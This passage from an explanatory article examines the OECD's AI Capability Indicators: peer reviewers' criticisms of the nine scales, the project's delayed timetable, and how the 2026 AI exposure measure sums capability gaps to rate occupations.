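The ratings cover an early preview of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, which the experts considered too unreliable to justify a higher rating for problem-solving. The OECD left o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition. AI has since advanced so far in mathematics and programming that the problem-solving rating is now out of date.

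### What the reviewers found

Peer reviewers identified several weaknesses, which the OECD lists in its chapter on method. One was that the scales sometimes compare AI with average people and sometimes with experts. The OECD proposes to make the comparisons consistent in a later version, or to vary them deliberately where that reflects a real difference.

Some of the top levels require abilities that no person has. Level 5 is supposed to match human ability, but in language it includes learning any language on the fly, and in social interaction it includes unlimited social memory. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, but a system could meet that definition and still fall short of level 5.

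The reviewers also found that the scales overlap. Level 4 of the problem-solving scale involves building rapport with users, which is a social skill, and level 5 of the language scale involves critical thinking, which has its own scale. One weakness can therefore lower AI's rating on several scales. The OECD plans to address the overlaps when it refines the structure, and to consider how to rate groups of AI systems working together.

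Many levels also have no adequate test, especially in social interaction and creativity. The OECD filled these gaps with expert judgement and proposed to develop new tests. This follows Elliott's argument for tasks that nobody has attempted, but some of the missing tests would cover things AI was already doing in 2024. For example, researchers had begun to measure the diversity of AI's creative work but had no comprehensive benchmark.

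Few people outside the project have published criticism of the indicators. The most relevant work is *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which makes a general argument about comparing AI with people. It rejects single reference points such as "average person" or "expert", and proposes that each level correspond to a proportion of the human population. For example, a level might mean that 60% of adults can do tasks of that difficulty.

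The OECD's first comparisons were precise because PIAAC provided population data. Switching to broad descriptions let the OECD cover more abilities, such as manipulation and social interaction, but without that data. The OECD could recover some of the data for the language scale by linking its levels to PIAAC questions, but no test of comparable scope exists for most of the other scales.

### The timetable

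In the project's first methodology report, *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), the OECD described its work as the first steps towards a "PISA for AI" and expected systematic assessment to follow in 2022 and 2023, but the team was still testing its methods in those years. The first ratings on the nine scales date from November 2024, and the OECD published them in June 2025.

The beta report set out another timetable, under which the OECD would update the ratings at the beginning of 2026 and launch a panel of experts for monthly surveys, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. The surveys would cover capabilities that public benchmarks miss and give early notice when researchers started work on tasks previously too hard for AI. There would also be a workshop in 2026 on which levels most needed new tests, so that work on them could begin in 2027.

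There is little sign that these plans stayed on schedule. The project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to May 2026 but no updated ratings, survey results or workshop. A workshop could have taken place without a publication, but new ratings would be easy to find. The indicators were still in beta in September 2026, according to Karamanli's report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

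The team's two priorities for the year, set out in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, were to update the indicators and link them to jobs. The team made visible progress on the second, presenting a database of occupations at a conference in April and publishing the OECD AI exposure measure on 26 May.

### From the scales to occupations

The exposure measure compares what AI can do on each of the nine scales with what an occupation requires. The OECD combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means AI is close to having the capabilities the job needs, so the job is more exposed.

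In 2025, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* described how specialists in different jobs would judge the capability levels needed for a sample of occupations and tasks. The team would then use AI and statistical methods to extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET and ESCO, the US and European databases that describe occupations by their tasks, skills and abilities. Elliott's earlier plan was for AI experts and job analysts to study 25 to 100 work tasks in detail and redesign each one around AI.

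The 2025 report uses teaching as its example. One of a teacher's tasks in O*NET is to adapt methods and materials to students' different needs. The OECD tentatively judged that this takes level 5 in language, to explain things clearly to students of different abilities and backgrounds, and level 4 in problem solving, to work out what is keeping a student from understanding. It also takes level 5 in social interaction, to respond to students' emotions and keep them motivated. With the ratings of November 2024, the gaps are:

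- language: 5 − 3 = 2
- problem solving: 4 − 2 = 2
- social interaction: 5 − 2 = 3

The total is 7 on these three scales alone. But no teacher has the unlimited social memory described at level 5, so the job specialists would have to either read that level loosely or choose level 4, which would reduce the gap by one.

The results for whole occupations are lower. Educational instruction had a gap of 5.8 across the nine scales, according to *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, an article on the 2026 measure in the trade magazine Wealth Professional. The two figures are not directly comparable, since adapting lessons is one of the harder parts of teaching and the 5.8 describes a whole group of occupations. Legal jobs also had a gap of 5.8, and community and social service jobs had the largest, at 6.4. Office and administrative support had a gap of only 0.8, with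 billing clerks and data entry workers at or near zero. These figures must be totals rather than averages, because the gap on one five-level scale cannot exceed 4.

Adding up the gaps between a job's requirements and AI's abilities can make the job look more exposed than it is. Suppose a kitchen job requires level 4 in manipulation, where AI is at level 2, and AI meets all the other requirements. The total gap is 2, less than the 2.6 for sales occupations, but a robot still couldn't do the job because it couldn't handle the food. The 2022 formula for occupational tasks had a similar flaw. Overlapping scales can have the opposite effect, because a social weakness that appears on two scales can be counted twice. The nine separate gaps are therefore more informative than the total, and they also show whether a job is more exposed to language models or to robots.

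The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the effects on jobs also depend on costs, regulation and how employers organise the work. It adds that the OECD may extend the method to individual tasks and countries.

The results are sensitive to how AI is rated. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If the index still uses the November 2024 ratings, the newest the OECD had listed by May 2026, it probably understates how exposed some of those occupations already are.
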